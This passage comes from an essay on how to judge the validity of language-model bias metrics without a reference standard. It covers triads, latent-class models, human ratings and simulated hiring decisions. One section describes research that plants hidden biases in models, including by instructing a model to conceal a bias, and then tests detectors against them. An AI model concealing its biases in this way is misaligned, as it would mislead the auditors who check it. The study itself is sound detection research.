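| 0.5 | 0.39 | 0.77 | 0.26 |

A and B are equally valid if the method effect is 0.4, and B is the most valid of the three if it is 0.5. The observed correlations are the same in every row, so researchers can't use them to tell which row is right. The method effect is a fourth unknown, and researchers would have to estimate it from other evidence, such as how strongly the same formats correlate when they are used to measure different biases.

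Schimmack reprints real correlations that have this problem. In a study of children's attention problems, mothers, fathers and teachers rated how well each child listened. The ratings correlated at 0.56 between mothers and fathers, 0.45 between mothers and teachers, and 0.44 between fathers and teachers. The method of triads gives validities of 0.76 for mothers, 0.74 for fathers and 0.59 for teachers, so parents seem to be the better judges. But parents see their child in the same home and can discuss the child's behavior with each other. If that adds 0.2 to their correlation, the corrected validities are 0.61 for mothers, 0.59 for fathers and 0.74 for teachers, and teachers would seem to be the better judges.

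In the same data, the raters also judged how organised each child was. The underlying "listening" and "organised" factors correlated at 0.99 in Schimmack's statistical model, so the raters evidently agreed about something broader than listening. The method of triads estimates how well each metric tracks what all three share, but it does not identify what that is. Three bias metrics that mostly reflect general capability could therefore all receive high validities.

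Sampling error makes the estimates worse. On a panel of 24 models, a correlation of 0.2 between B and C has a standard error of about 0.2. If the correlation came out at 0.15 instead, the formula would give A a validity of 1.10, which is impossible. If it came out slightly negative, there would be no solution.

A fourth metric, D, allows a partial check. If one construct explains all the correlations, r_AB × r_CD, r_AC × r_BD and r_AD × r_BC should be equal, because each is the product of all four validities. A method shared only by A and C would make these products differ. The check would not detect an unwanted influence that accounts for all the agreement among the four metrics, because the products would still be equal.

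### Majority vote

Researchers who instead treat the majority verdict of several metrics or judges as the truth are also relying on independent errors. Suppose judges A and B are each right 80% of the time and always give the same verdict because they use the same underlying model. Judge C uses a different model, makes unrelated errors and is right 95% of the time. A and B decide every vote, so the majority verdict is right only 80% of the time.

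Scoring the judges by their agreement with the majority makes this worse. A and B score 100%. C agrees with them only when all three are right or all three are wrong, which happens in 0.95 × 0.80 + 0.05 × 0.20 = 77% of cases, so the most accurate judge gets the lowest score.

A vote among bias metrics would have the same weakness. If four of five metrics use multiple-choice questions, the result depends mostly on how models handle that format. Averaging standard scores has the same problem to a lesser degree.

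### Latent-class models

Medicine has a more careful way to evaluate tests without a reference standard. Latent-class models treat the true state of each case, such as infected or not infected, as an unobserved category, and estimate it together with the accuracy of the tests. In 1979, Dawid and Skene published a method for estimating the error rates of several observers, and in 1980, Hui and Walter published one for diagnostic tests.

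Each test has two unknowns. Its sensitivity (Se) is the share of positive cases that it detects, and its specificity (Sp) is the share of negative cases that it clears. The prevalence, π, is the share of all cases that are truly positive. If two tests make independent errors among the positive cases and among the negative ones, then

P(both positive) = π × Se₁ × Se₂ + (1 − π) × (1 − Sp₁) × (1 − Sp₂).

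Similar equations cover the other three combinations of results. As *True versus Apparent Malaria Infection Prevalence* explains, the four probabilities add up to 1, so there are only three independent equations for five unknowns.

For example, two judges, A and B, check 100 reference letters for gender bias. Both flag the same 30 letters, each flags 10 more that the other passes, and both pass the remaining 50. If A is always right, 40 letters are biased, and B flags 30 of those 40 (75%) and passes 50 of the other 60 (83%). If B is always right, A gets the same percentages, so the counts cannot show which judge is right.

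More tests or more populations provide more equations:

| Design | Independent observed proportions | Unknowns |
|---|---|---|
| Two tests, one population | 3 | 5 |
| Two tests, two populations | 6 | 6 |
| Three tests, one population | 7 | 7 |
| Four tests, one population | 15 | 9 |

Hui and Walter used two populations with different prevalences. With only one population, researchers usually need at least three tests, a condition that *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* calls a "rule of three".

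Even with enough equations, there may be more than one answer. *Use of latent class models to accommodate inter-laboratory variation* notes that usually two mirror-image solutions fit equally well. One might give a laboratory a sensitivity of 90%, and the other, with the positive and negative categories swapped, a false-positive rate of 90%. The choice is easy for a laboratory test, because an error rate that high is implausible. For bias metrics, it requires outside evidence that the metrics are at least positively related to bias.

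*Application of Bayesian modeling for diagnostic assays of Mycobacterium avium subsp. paratuberculosis* sets out the three assumptions of Hui and Walter's design: the tests have the same sensitivity and specificity in both populations, the populations differ in prevalence, and the tests' errors are independent given the true state. Bias metrics can easily violate all three. If the two populations are letters from an old model and letters from a new one, a judge may catch the old model's crude stereotypes but miss the new model's subtler ones, so its sensitivity differs between the populations. If the two models write biased letters equally often, the second population adds no information.

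The most doubtful assumption is that errors are independent. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* gives two common reasons why it fails: tests often work in similar ways, and severe cases may be easier for every test to detect. Both reasons apply to bias, since judges share training data and almost any judge will notice a letter that openly insults women.

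Medical researchers disagree about when the assumption is safe. The study of paratuberculosis, a disease of sheep and goats, rejected it for two ELISA tests because both measured the same biological process. *Diagnostic accuracy of three tests for Salmonella Typhi infection in adult patients* accepted it for three typhoid tests because they had different targets, although two of the three detect antibodies. The stricter approach seems better suited to bias metrics, since many of them share a format or a judge.

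If the assumption is wrong, a latent-class model can fit perfectly and still give false results. In the voting example, judges A and B always agree and are right 80% of the time. The model can fit the verdicts exactly by treating A and B as perfect and giving C an accuracy of 77%, and nothing in the data would reveal the error.

A latent-class model also needs every test to examine the same cases. BBQ and a hiring test have different items, so those items can't serve as the cases. Researchers could use whole language models as the cases instead, but a panel of 24 is a very small sample for estimating seven proportions. The method also assumes that each letter is either biased or unbiased. If two judges apply different definitions of bias, there is no single true category for the latent-class model to recover.

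### Modelling what judges share

Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, tried to drop the assumption that judges' errors are independent. Their method treats scores as the result of both a text's true quality and confounders, meaning other features, such as length, that influence many judges at once.

CARE starts from how strongly each pair of judges is related after controlling for all the other judges. It splits these relationships into direct links between particular judges and the effects of a few hidden factors that influence many judges. One version identifies the factor for quality and weights each judge by how strongly it reflects that factor. Another version, for data with distinct categories such as good and bad answers, divides the judges into three groups with no strong direct links between the groups. It then compares the groups much as the method of triads compares three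 metrics.

Separating the factors requires further assumptions. If quality and length both influence the judges, the same correlations could also come from two other factors, each a mixture of quality and length. The first version of CARE rules this out by assuming that the factors are independent, differ in strength and affect the judges in unrelated patterns. To decide which factor is quality, Zhao and colleagues usually choose the one with the strongest shared effect, because they expect quality to influence judges more widely than any confounder does.

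They tested CARE on twelve datasets with 11 to 20 small judges each, and compared the combined scores with existing labels, such as human ratings. CARE had the lowest error on all six datasets with numerical scores and the highest accuracy on five of the six with categories or preferences. The largest reduction in error was 26.8% relative to a majority vote. On that dataset, CARE reduced error by only about 8% relative to the best other method.

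The results also show that these assumptions are risky. Dawid and Skene's method, which ignores shared confounders, was less accurate than a simple majority vote on three of the six datasets with categories or preferences. On one of those three, it was right 55% of the time and the vote 70%. On SHP, a dataset of human preferences between texts, one version of CARE had the highest accuracy of any method, at 70%, and the other had the lowest, at 54%. Without the human labels, a researcher would not have known which version to trust.

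CARE's rule that the strongest shared factor is the right one is its main weakness for measuring bias. If the judges share a prejudice against texts that mention Muslims, that prejudice could be the strongest factor, and CARE would then mistake it for the right one. Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human ratings to identify the quality factor when the rule may fail. That would help if people agree on what counts as bias, but the method would then need more than the judges' scores.

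### Accepted metrics that contradict one another

BiasLens, the method with which Gao and colleagues measured bias from a model's internal activity, shows what can happen when a new metric has several accepted ones to match. They compared it with four measures of how a model judges the sentiment of reviews:

- F1 difference compares performance on positive and negative reviews.
- Equal opportunity difference compares how often the model recognises positive reviews that do and don't mention a concept such as food.
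- Individual fairness measures how much the model's output changes between sentences that differ only in sentiment.
- Group fairness measures how far the outputs for each group are from the overall pattern.

Higher scores are meant to indicate more bias on all four. The table gives their rank correlations with BiasLens across six concepts.

| Comparison metric | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
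|---|---|---|---|
| F1 difference | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.71 |
| Equal opportunity difference | 0.14 | 0.89 | −0.94 |
| Individual fairness | 0.43 | 0.77 | −0.71 |
| Group fairness | 0.26 | 0.77 | 1.00 |

On Llama, BiasLens agrees perfectly with group fairness but ranks the concepts in almost the reverse order from equal opportunity difference. Two researchers who each compared it with only one of these metrics would both report accurate numbers but reach opposite conclusions about its validity.

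The accepted metrics contradict each other. On Llama, BiasLens and group fairness rank the six concepts identically, so group fairness must have the same −0.94 rank correlation with equal opportunity difference as BiasLens. By the limit for two metrics, group fairness and equal opportunity difference can't both have a rank correlation above 0.17 with the true order. This holds for these six concepts whatever their true order is, though new concepts might give different correlations.

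Gao and colleagues argue that BiasLens balances several fairness signals instead of copying one of them. This fits the results for Gemma 2 9B, where all the correlations are high. But on Llama, BiasLens matches one metric's ranking exactly and largely reverses two of the others. A majority vote among the four accepted metrics wouldn't show which ranking is right, because they split evenly there. F1 difference and group fairness agree with each other, but they rank the concepts in roughly the opposite order from individual fairness and equal opportunity difference, which also agree with each other.

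### Validity as a causal claim

Some theorists think correlation is the wrong basis for validity. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, say that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the test's results. On this account, a gender-bias metric is valid if models really differ in gender bias and those differences cause differences in their scores.

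Two bias metrics could correlate because both depend on a model's size, even if they measure different things. Similarly, the loudness of thunder and the brightness of lightning correlate strongly because both depend on the size and distance of the same electrical discharge, but a microphone that records thunder doesn't measure brightness.

A valid metric can also fail to correlate with what it measures. If ten rods have the same length, a ruler's readings can't correlate with their lengths, yet the ruler still measures length. A bias metric might show no correlation with true bias on a panel of nearly identical models, but still respond correctly if one of them became more biased. Unlike the causal account of how a metric works, the validity coefficient therefore depends on the panel of models tested.

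Schimmack defends correlational evidence about a construct, provided that researchers use at least three independent methods and an explicit causal model of how the construct and other influences affect each score. Schimmack treats a construct as a common cause that researchers can study through the correlations it produces. For example, cities with more churches have more murders because both numbers rise with population, so the correlation between them provides information about population size.

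Schimmack also treats validity as a matter of degree. Multi-method studies suggest that about 30% to 50% of the variance in psychological rating scales reflects the intended construct, and Schimmack doubts that measures below 30% have much practical use. This share is the square of the validity coefficient, so 30% corresponds to a coefficient of 0.55. Two metrics at that level would correlate at only 0.3 if their errors were independent, so a low correlation can occur even when both metrics are just about usable.

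Both positions require the construct to influence the scores, so they are closer than they first appear. Borsboom and colleagues define what must be true of a valid test, and Schimmack describes how to gather evidence for it. Schimmack's approach is reasonable where independent methods exist, but bias metrics often don't meet that condition, judging by how strongly scores from the same benchmark correlate across different biases.

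The causal account requires the attribute to exist, but "gender bias" may be only a shared name for several separate tendencies. *A Defense and Definition of Construct Validity in Psychology* (2022) distinguishes the validity of a measure from the legitimacy of the construct. BBQ might validly measure how often a model gives stereotyped answers when a description leaves the answer open, even if that tendency is too narrow to be called "gender bias".

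Higgins, Kaplan and colleagues (2026) build on the causal account in *Rethinking psychological measurement* and argue that it can improve how psychologists validate their measures. The account suggests testing a bias metric by changing one model's bias, keeping everything else as similar as possible, and checking whether the metric's score changes too. This is a more direct test than comparing scores across a panel of models, which differ in size, training data and caution as well as in bias.

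## What can stand in for a trusted reference

A researcher who makes one copy of a model more biased than another knows which copy should score higher, even without a reference standard. Researchers can also partly check a metric by comparing it with human ratings or simulated decisions, examining its mathematics, or testing whether it is consistent with itself. All of these checks work only if the researcher already trusts something else, such as the raters or the method used to add the bias.

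### Deliberately altered bias

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) used planted bias to test an automatic bias detector. The detector writes two versions of a job, loan or university application that differ in one attribute, such as the applicant's gender, and checks whether a model's decisions differ. It looks only for hidden biases, so it discards an attribute if it often appears among the model's stated reasons.

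The researchers planted each bias in the system prompt of Gemma 3 27B and told the model either to hide it or to state it openly. They tested 20 attributes, each in two directions and both hidden and open, for a total of 80 cases. The detector found 34 of the 40 hidden biases, identified the direction correctly in all 34, and correctly discarded all 40 open ones.

This is good evidence that the detector responds to bias, but weaker evidence about false alarms, because all 80 cases contained a planted bias. The planted biases may also have been unusually easy to find. The hidden biases the detector found in unaltered models changed acceptance rates by only about 1.5 to 6 percentage points, and an explicit instruction could easily have a larger effect.

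Researchers can also train a bias into a model, though it may be narrower than they intended. In *Do Bias Benchmarks Generalise?*, Bokkahalli Satish, Henter and Székely (2025) took three models that accept spoken questions and trained copies to prefer stereotypical, anti-stereotypical or neutral answers on one multiple-choice test of gender bias. They then gave the copies a second such test. The table shows how often Qwen2-Audio chose the anti-stereotypical answer before and after it was trained to do so on Spoken StereoSet.

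| Test | Speaker's voice | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken StereoSet (new items) | Female | 43% | 99% |
| Spoken StereoSet (new items) | Male | 50% | 100% |
| SAGE | Female | 23% | 25% |
| SAGE | Male | 27% | 53% |

SAGE asks about people in stereotyped occupations, such as whether a nurse or a doctor was late. The planted preference partly carried over to SAGE with male voices, but with female voices the change amounted to one more answer out of 60. Another model, LLaMA-Omni, was trained to give neutral answers on SAGE, then answered "none of the above" to more than 70% of the Spoken StereoSet questions, although that wasn't one of the options. When the altered models gave career advice or told stories, their answers changed only modestly and inconsistently.

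Bokkahalli Satish and colleagues conclude that multiple-choice tests are poor predictors of longer answers. However, the result is ambiguous as a check on SAGE. SAGE may have missed a real change in gender bias, or the training may have taught the model little more than how to answer Spoken StereoSet questions, in which case a small change on SAGE is correct. Planting a bias was supposed to make a separate measurement of it unnecessary, but a researcher would need one to decide between these explanations.

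Reducing a bias raises the same problem. *Textual Entailment and Token Probability as Bias Evaluation Metrics* (Felkner, Lim and May, 2025) applies two metrics built from the same stereotypes to nine older models and two debiased versions of each. One debiased version was trained further on news about LGBTQ+ people, and the other on tweets from the community. The first metric compares sentence probabilities, much as CrowS-Pairs does. The second tests whether the model classifies one statement as following from another, such as whether "Riley is just confused" follows more from "Riley is nonbinary" than from "Riley is cisgender" (not transgender).

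The sentence-probability score fell in all 18 debiased versions, while the entailment score fell in ten and rose in eight. Anyone who trusted the debiasing would blame the entailment metric. Felkner and colleagues suggest instead that this metric is better at finding bias that the debiasing left behind, such as stereotypes about drug use. The scores can't show which explanation is right. The debiasing training acted directly on word probabilities, so it may have lowered the sentence-probability score without changing much else. Each model also needed training on about 400,000 general examples before it could do the entailment task, and this may have added noise or changed the bias again.

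Even a planted bias that researchers have verified may be easier to measure than one that arose in ordinary training. Researchers usually plant a bias by training a model on a small, narrow dataset instead of the varied text used in ordinary training. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) finds that training on narrow datasets leaves artificially strong traces in a model's internal activity.

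In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven training methods to plant harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, in small models. Each quirk was about equally strong across methods, but tools that read a model's internals found it far more easily with some methods than with others. Quirks planted with the most realistic training were often among the hardest to find. These tools aren't bias metrics, but WEAT and other intrinsic metrics also read a model's internals and could have the same weakness.

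The test material can also be unrealistic. According to *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026), a bias test based on internal representations can have an AUC of 1.0 on counterfactual text but only 0.55 to 0.75 on realistic text (0.5 is chance).

A stronger version of the check would plant the same bias at several strengths and test whether the score rises with the strength of the bias. It would also include two control copies of the model, one given an equal amount of training on unrelated text and the other given a different bias. If a gender-bias metric moved as much for either control as for the planted gender bias, it would be responding to the training itself or to bias in general. The control with unrelated text matters because narrow training can damage a model's general abilities, as *How to train your model organism* (2026) warns, and that damage alone could change a bias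 score.

### Human ratings

Researchers can also ask people whether a model's answers are biased. This works for long, free-form answers and doesn't require altering the model, but the ratings depend on who the raters are, what they see and what they are asked.

In *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs*, Staab, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026) used human ratings to check a language-model judge. They generated about 400 realistic requests in which the user mentions their sex, race or religion. In one, the user asks for an email about how to divide a company's shares among three founders. Grok 4 proposed 40% for the user if male and an equal share of 33% if female. The judge, GPT-5 mini, compared the answers given to each group and rated the bias from 1 (none) to 5 (strong).

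The researchers recruited 75 people online to rate the same material. Each survey included a trap comparison with two identical answers, and 26 people failed it by reporting a difference. The researchers removed them and two others who gave nearly constant ratings, leaving 47 raters. On the 259 comparisons with more than one remaining rater, the ratings had an average standard deviation of 0.8 points. People differed from each other about as much as they differed from the judge, and they generally gave higher ratings where the judge did.

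So the judge is about as good a substitute for one rater as another rater would be. That standard is easy to meet when raters disagree this much, but random disagreement matters less for averages over many questions. The nine models' average bias scores for sex ranged from 1.41 (GPT-5) to 1.95 (Qwen3-235B). With one rater for each of the 145 questions about sex, rater noise would add a standard error of only about 0.8/√145, or 0.07, to each average. Averaging would not reduce the effect of a tendency that all the raters shared, such as overlooking differences in tone.

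The raters may well have overlooked tone, because they read summaries instead of the full answers. Some answers ran to a page, so another language model summarised them in about six bullet points. Staab and colleagues acknowledge that the summaries lose stylistic detail, and give this as one reason why the human ratings were more bunched together than the judge's. However, some bunching of the averages is normal when two sets of ratings correlate imperfectly.

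Raters can agree more when they are asked simpler questions. In *Developing A Framework to Support Human Evaluation of Bias*, Healey, Byrum and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o and an earlier system give free-text answers to BBQ questions. At first, raters coded each answer for certainty, safety statements and the quality of its reasoning. This scheme required extensive training, and the raters agreed poorly.

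Healey and colleagues then noticed that bias was easier to see when they compared two answers side by side with the people's names reversed. In one pair, when asked who doesn't value equal rights, the model wrote that "it appears that" the grandson doesn't, but stated the same thing about the grandfather as a fact. They therefore replaced the coding scheme with the single question of whether the model answers equivalently when the names are reversed. Software removed the plainly equivalent pairs, so people had to read only the rest.

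Healey and colleagues don't report agreement figures for the new question, but other studies suggest that narrow questions improve agreement. The two people who checked model output for misgendering agreed on nearly every passage, and two members of Arcuschin's team reached a kappa of 0.74 when judging whether a model had cited an attribute as a reason for its decision.

A narrow question can also leave out part of what researchers want to measure. Name reversal treats every difference between two answers as bias, but good health advice, for example, may differ between men and women. Staab and colleagues' judge separately rates whether the user's group is relevant to the question.

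Human raters can also find faults in the benchmark itself. Healey and colleagues' raters objected to a BBQ item in which police question a Muslim man and a Jewish man about a shooting, then arrest one of them. BBQ asks who was responsible and expects the model to name the arrested man, but one model answered "unknown" because there had been no trial. More than one rater agreed with the model, and the team dropped the item. A metric that agreed perfectly with BBQ's answer key would have counted that answer as an error.

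Deciding **whose judgement counts** is hardest when carelessness doesn't fully explain why raters disagree. One of Staab and colleagues' prompts comes from a parent whom a teacher had asked to repeat things several times. Qwen3-235B's script for a white parent offered to rephrase or slow down, while its script for a Hispanic parent asked for an interpreter. If nine of ten raters score this pair 1 and the only Hispanic rater scores it 5, the average is 1.4, close to "no bias". That average is a sensible summary if the Hispanic rater was careless, but it hides the most informative rating if they recognised an insult that the others missed.

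One option is to let the people who would suffer the harm define it, as the dataset behind Felkner and colleagues' study does. Its 173 harmful descriptions come from a survey of LGBTQ+ people, and members of the community annotated them. This is good reason to think the stereotypes matter, but it doesn't establish how to score a model. Sentence probabilities and entailment produced very different results from the same list, with a highest r² between them of 0.33, or a correlation of about 0.57 in magnitude.

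Members of a group also disagree with one another, and a metric for several groups needs a rule for combining their views. Researchers can at least publish ratings separately for each group of raters, which would make it easy to spot a metric that matches the overall average but not the ratings of the group concerned.

### Decisions and outcomes

For some uses, the harm is a decision against someone, such as denying them an interview. Researchers can simulate the decision many times and check whether a bias metric predicts who loses out. *Do Prevalent Bias Metrics Capture Allocational Harms from LLMs?* (Cyberey, Ji and Evans, 2025) did this with ten open models and two tasks.

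In the first task, models scored résumés for four jobs. Each pool had eight candidates, one for each combination of two genders and four racial groups, with names indicating the group. In the second task, models graded English essays by native speakers and by learners from ten countries. The researchers selected a fixed number of the highest-scoring candidates. They then measured the gap in selection rates between each group and a reference group (white men for résumés, native speakers for essays), once among all candidates and once among qualified candidates only.

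They then compared these gaps with four bias metrics calculated from the models' scores. The average gap is the difference between two groups' average scores. Jensen–Shannon divergence and earth mover's distance measure how far two groups' distributions of scores differ, without saying which group does better. The rank-biserial correlation takes every possible pair with one candidate from each group and calculates

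RB = share of pairs in which A scores higher − share in which B scores higher.

| Correlation with the selection gap | Résumés, all | Résumés, qualified | Essays, all | Essays, qualified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average gap | 0.13 | −0.02 | 0.89 | 0.70 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | −0.19 | 0.48 | 0.79 | −0.19 |
| Earth mover's distance | −0.09 | −0.06 | 0.86 | 0.48 |
| Rank-biserial correlation | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.89 |

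For résumés, the average gap and earth mover's distance were useless as predictors. The common metrics often ranked more biased models as fairer, so an employer who used them to choose a model could have picked one of the most biased. The rank-biserial correlation did well on both tasks.

An average can mislead. Suppose a model gives four women scores of 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.2, and four men 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.5. Both groups average 0.65, so the average gap is zero. But if an employer compares one woman with one man and picks the higher score, the woman is chosen in 12 of the 16 possible pairs. The 0.2 lowers the women's average without affecting the other three women's chances. The résumé scores in the study had many such outliers, while the essay scores were more evenly spread, which may be why averages worked better for essays.

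The rank-biserial correlation for these eight people is 12/16 − 4/16, or 0.5, which equals the gap in selection rates, 75% minus 25%. With two candidates and one place, the metric and the outcome are the same quantity. The match is looser in the study's larger pools, but its high correlations are still partly built in, because the same scores produced both the metric and the selections. The finding is still useful, because the average gap also came from those scores and failed.

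This kind of reference requires that the user select the top-scoring candidates, without human reviewers overruling the model, and that the gap in selection be a harm. The second condition is doubtful for the essays, because native speakers may write better English than learners. Looking only at qualified candidates helps, but Cyberey and colleagues defined "qualified" by existing ratings of the essays, so the outcome depends on those ratings, which must also be trusted.

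Bai and colleagues tested whether their word-association prompt predicts decisions. GPT-4 did the association task, then wrote short profiles of two people and assigned each a role. In one version, it decided whether Julia or Ben should lead a workshop on weddings and which should lead one on management. Each one-point rise in the association score multiplied the odds of a decision against the marginalised group by about 2.7. If a score of 0 meant even odds, about 73% of decisions would go against that group at a score of 1. Scores from embeddings predicted the decisions less well, but they came from separate OpenAI embedding models because GPT-4's own embeddings aren't public.

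Bai and colleagues chose decisions that closely mirror the association test, which they acknowledge may make the result less realistic. GPT-4 also did both tasks in a single prompt, so the word associations it had just produced may have influenced its decision. When the researchers asked about one person at a time, the decisions were less biased. In Abdullah X's study of Chilean surnames, strong associations hardly affected decisions.

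The result also concerns variation within GPT-4, not differences between models. Across Bai and colleagues' eight models, larger ones tended to have stronger word associations, but bias in decisions seemed unrelated to size. The association prompt may therefore be little help in choosing between models, as Lum and colleagues' short test was.

Finally, not every decision is a good reference. One prompt asks which of two preschoolers, one Black and one white, should draw the word "painful" and which should draw "joyful". A consistent pattern in the answers reveals a stereotype, but the choice is much less clearly harmful than denying a qualified applicant an interview.

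### What a formula responds to

Mathematics can sometimes explain why two metrics disagree without any reference at all. Aka, Burke and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Model Biases in the Absence of Ground Truth*, did this for software that labels photographs. They wanted to know which labels, out of thousands, the software linked most strongly with "woman" or "man", and compared several ways to calculate the gap. Two of them, for a label y, are

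difference = P(y given woman) − P(y given man)

PMI gap = ln[P(y given woman) / P(y given man)].

The second is the gap in pointwise mutual information after the terms for the label's overall frequency cancel. The table shows both for a common label and a rare one, using invented figures.

| Label | Share of women's photos | Share of men's photos | Difference | PMI gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smile | 40% | 30% | 0.10 | 0.29 |
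| Eyelash extension | 0.2% | 0.01% | 0.0019 | 3.00 |

"Smile" is about fifty times as biased as "eyelash extension" by the difference, but only about a tenth as biased by the PMI gap. Both metrics are positive whenever a label is more common with women, so they always agree on the direction of bias. But they can rank labels in opposite orders, even with unlimited data.

Aka and colleagues used partial derivatives to find how each metric changes with the joint probability of "woman" and a label. The difference changes at a rate of 1/P(woman), which is the same for every label. The PMI gap changes at a rate of 1/P(woman and label), which is very large for a rare label. In their data, the 100 labels with the largest differences each appeared on at least 6,104 images, while the 100 with the largest PMI gaps appeared on between 15 and 10,551.

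Noise strengthens the pattern. If a label appears on 20 photos of women and one of a man, out of equal numbers of photos of each, its PMI gap is ln 20, or 3.0. One more labeled photo of a man would cut the gap to 2.3. The derivative of the PMI gap with respect to the label's overall frequency is zero, so it doesn't reveal this sensitivity. A researcher therefore has to consider sampling error as well as the formula.

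Aka and colleagues recommend a normalised version of PMI because its top 100 labels include both rare and common ones. This practical reason doesn't show that the normalised scores are closer to the true bias. Someone worried about how many images carry a stereotype has reason to prefer the difference, while someone looking for labels used almost exclusively for women has reason to prefer the ratio.

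A tester faces the same choice when comparing the probabilities that a language model gives to "he" and "she". But the method needs an explicit formula, so it can't show what affects a language-model judge's rating of a letter.

### Agreement with itself

In the 1840s, the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault faced a similar problem with thermometers. Mercury and air thermometers that agreed at the freezing and boiling points of water could disagree at other temperatures. He couldn't check which substance expanded evenly with temperature without a thermometer already known to be right. The philosopher Hasok Chang tells the story in *Inventing Temperature* (2004).

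Regnault set a weaker requirement, that thermometers of the same type agree with each other, as they should if the type is accurate, because an object has only one temperature at a time. He tested this by varying features that shouldn't matter. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass disagreed by several degrees at high temperatures, because the glass expanded too. Air thermometers agreed closely even when he filled them with air at different densities. He therefore preferred air thermometers, without assuming how any substance expands.

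A researcher can test a bias metric in the same way by keeping the model fixed and varying the names, templates, option order or scoring details. This goes further than a reliability check, which redraws items from the same design. Felkner and colleagues' entailment metrics failed such a test. The eight metrics converted the same entailment probabilities into bias scores in different ways, and only five of the 28 pairs of metrics had an r² above 0.5. Two of those five pairs used very similar formulas. The reworded templates that Delobelle and colleagues tried on BERT also failed.

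*Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* (2025) reports that metrics counting which pronoun a model chooses were the most sensitive to changes in the prompt. A small shift in probability, say from 51% to 49% for "he", can flip the choice. To separate such instability from bias, *Compared to What?* (2026) measures how much a model's output changes when a biography's gender is swapped, then subtracts the change produced by a baseline alteration. All its metrics still detected a gender effect, though its size and statistical significance varied by metric.

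A metric can give consistent results and still be wrong. A model that always gives BBQ's neutral answer scores zero whatever names or wording the questions use, just as thermometers stuck at 20 degrees would all agree. Regnault's thermometers, by contrast, responded to heat. Consistency is therefore more convincing when the metric also responds to planted bias, though it may still be responding to the wrong feature of that bias.

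The comparison with temperature also assumes that bias has one value, and that researchers know which features are incidental. *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* found that when a prompt made clear that it was testing for gender bias, models used fewer male pronouns and more neutral, and sometimes more female, ones. A researcher could call this an error caused by the prompt, but it could also be a real difference between how models behave in tests and elsewhere. In that case, a metric that gave the same score in both settings would miss the difference.

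### Choosing the reference for a use

Users can avoid some of these problems by naming the harm and the setting before they choose a reference. For example, an employer might plan to interview the ten highest-scoring of 200 applicants. The harm is that qualified people lose interviews because of their gender. A suitable reference is a simulation that uses the employer's own job adverts, the same résumés under different names, and ten interview places. The number of places matters because a model could give women and men the same average score and still put more men in the top ten.

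If the same employer uses the model to write feedback to rejected applicants, the simulation doesn't help, because the harm is condescending or stereotyped text. The better reference is ratings of the full letters by readers, including people from the groups concerned. A developer testing whether a debiasing method works could start with altered copies of a model and the controls described above, then check the finished product on its task.

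A user who can run the reference on every candidate model doesn't need the metric. The metric becomes useful when the reference is too expensive to repeat, for instance when every new version of a model would need a fresh panel of raters. The user then has to recheck the link between the metric and the reference whenever the task changes. In Cyberey and colleagues' study, the average gap correlated with selection at 0.89 on essays, but an auditor who relied on that result would have had almost no warning of who lost out when the same models screened résumés.
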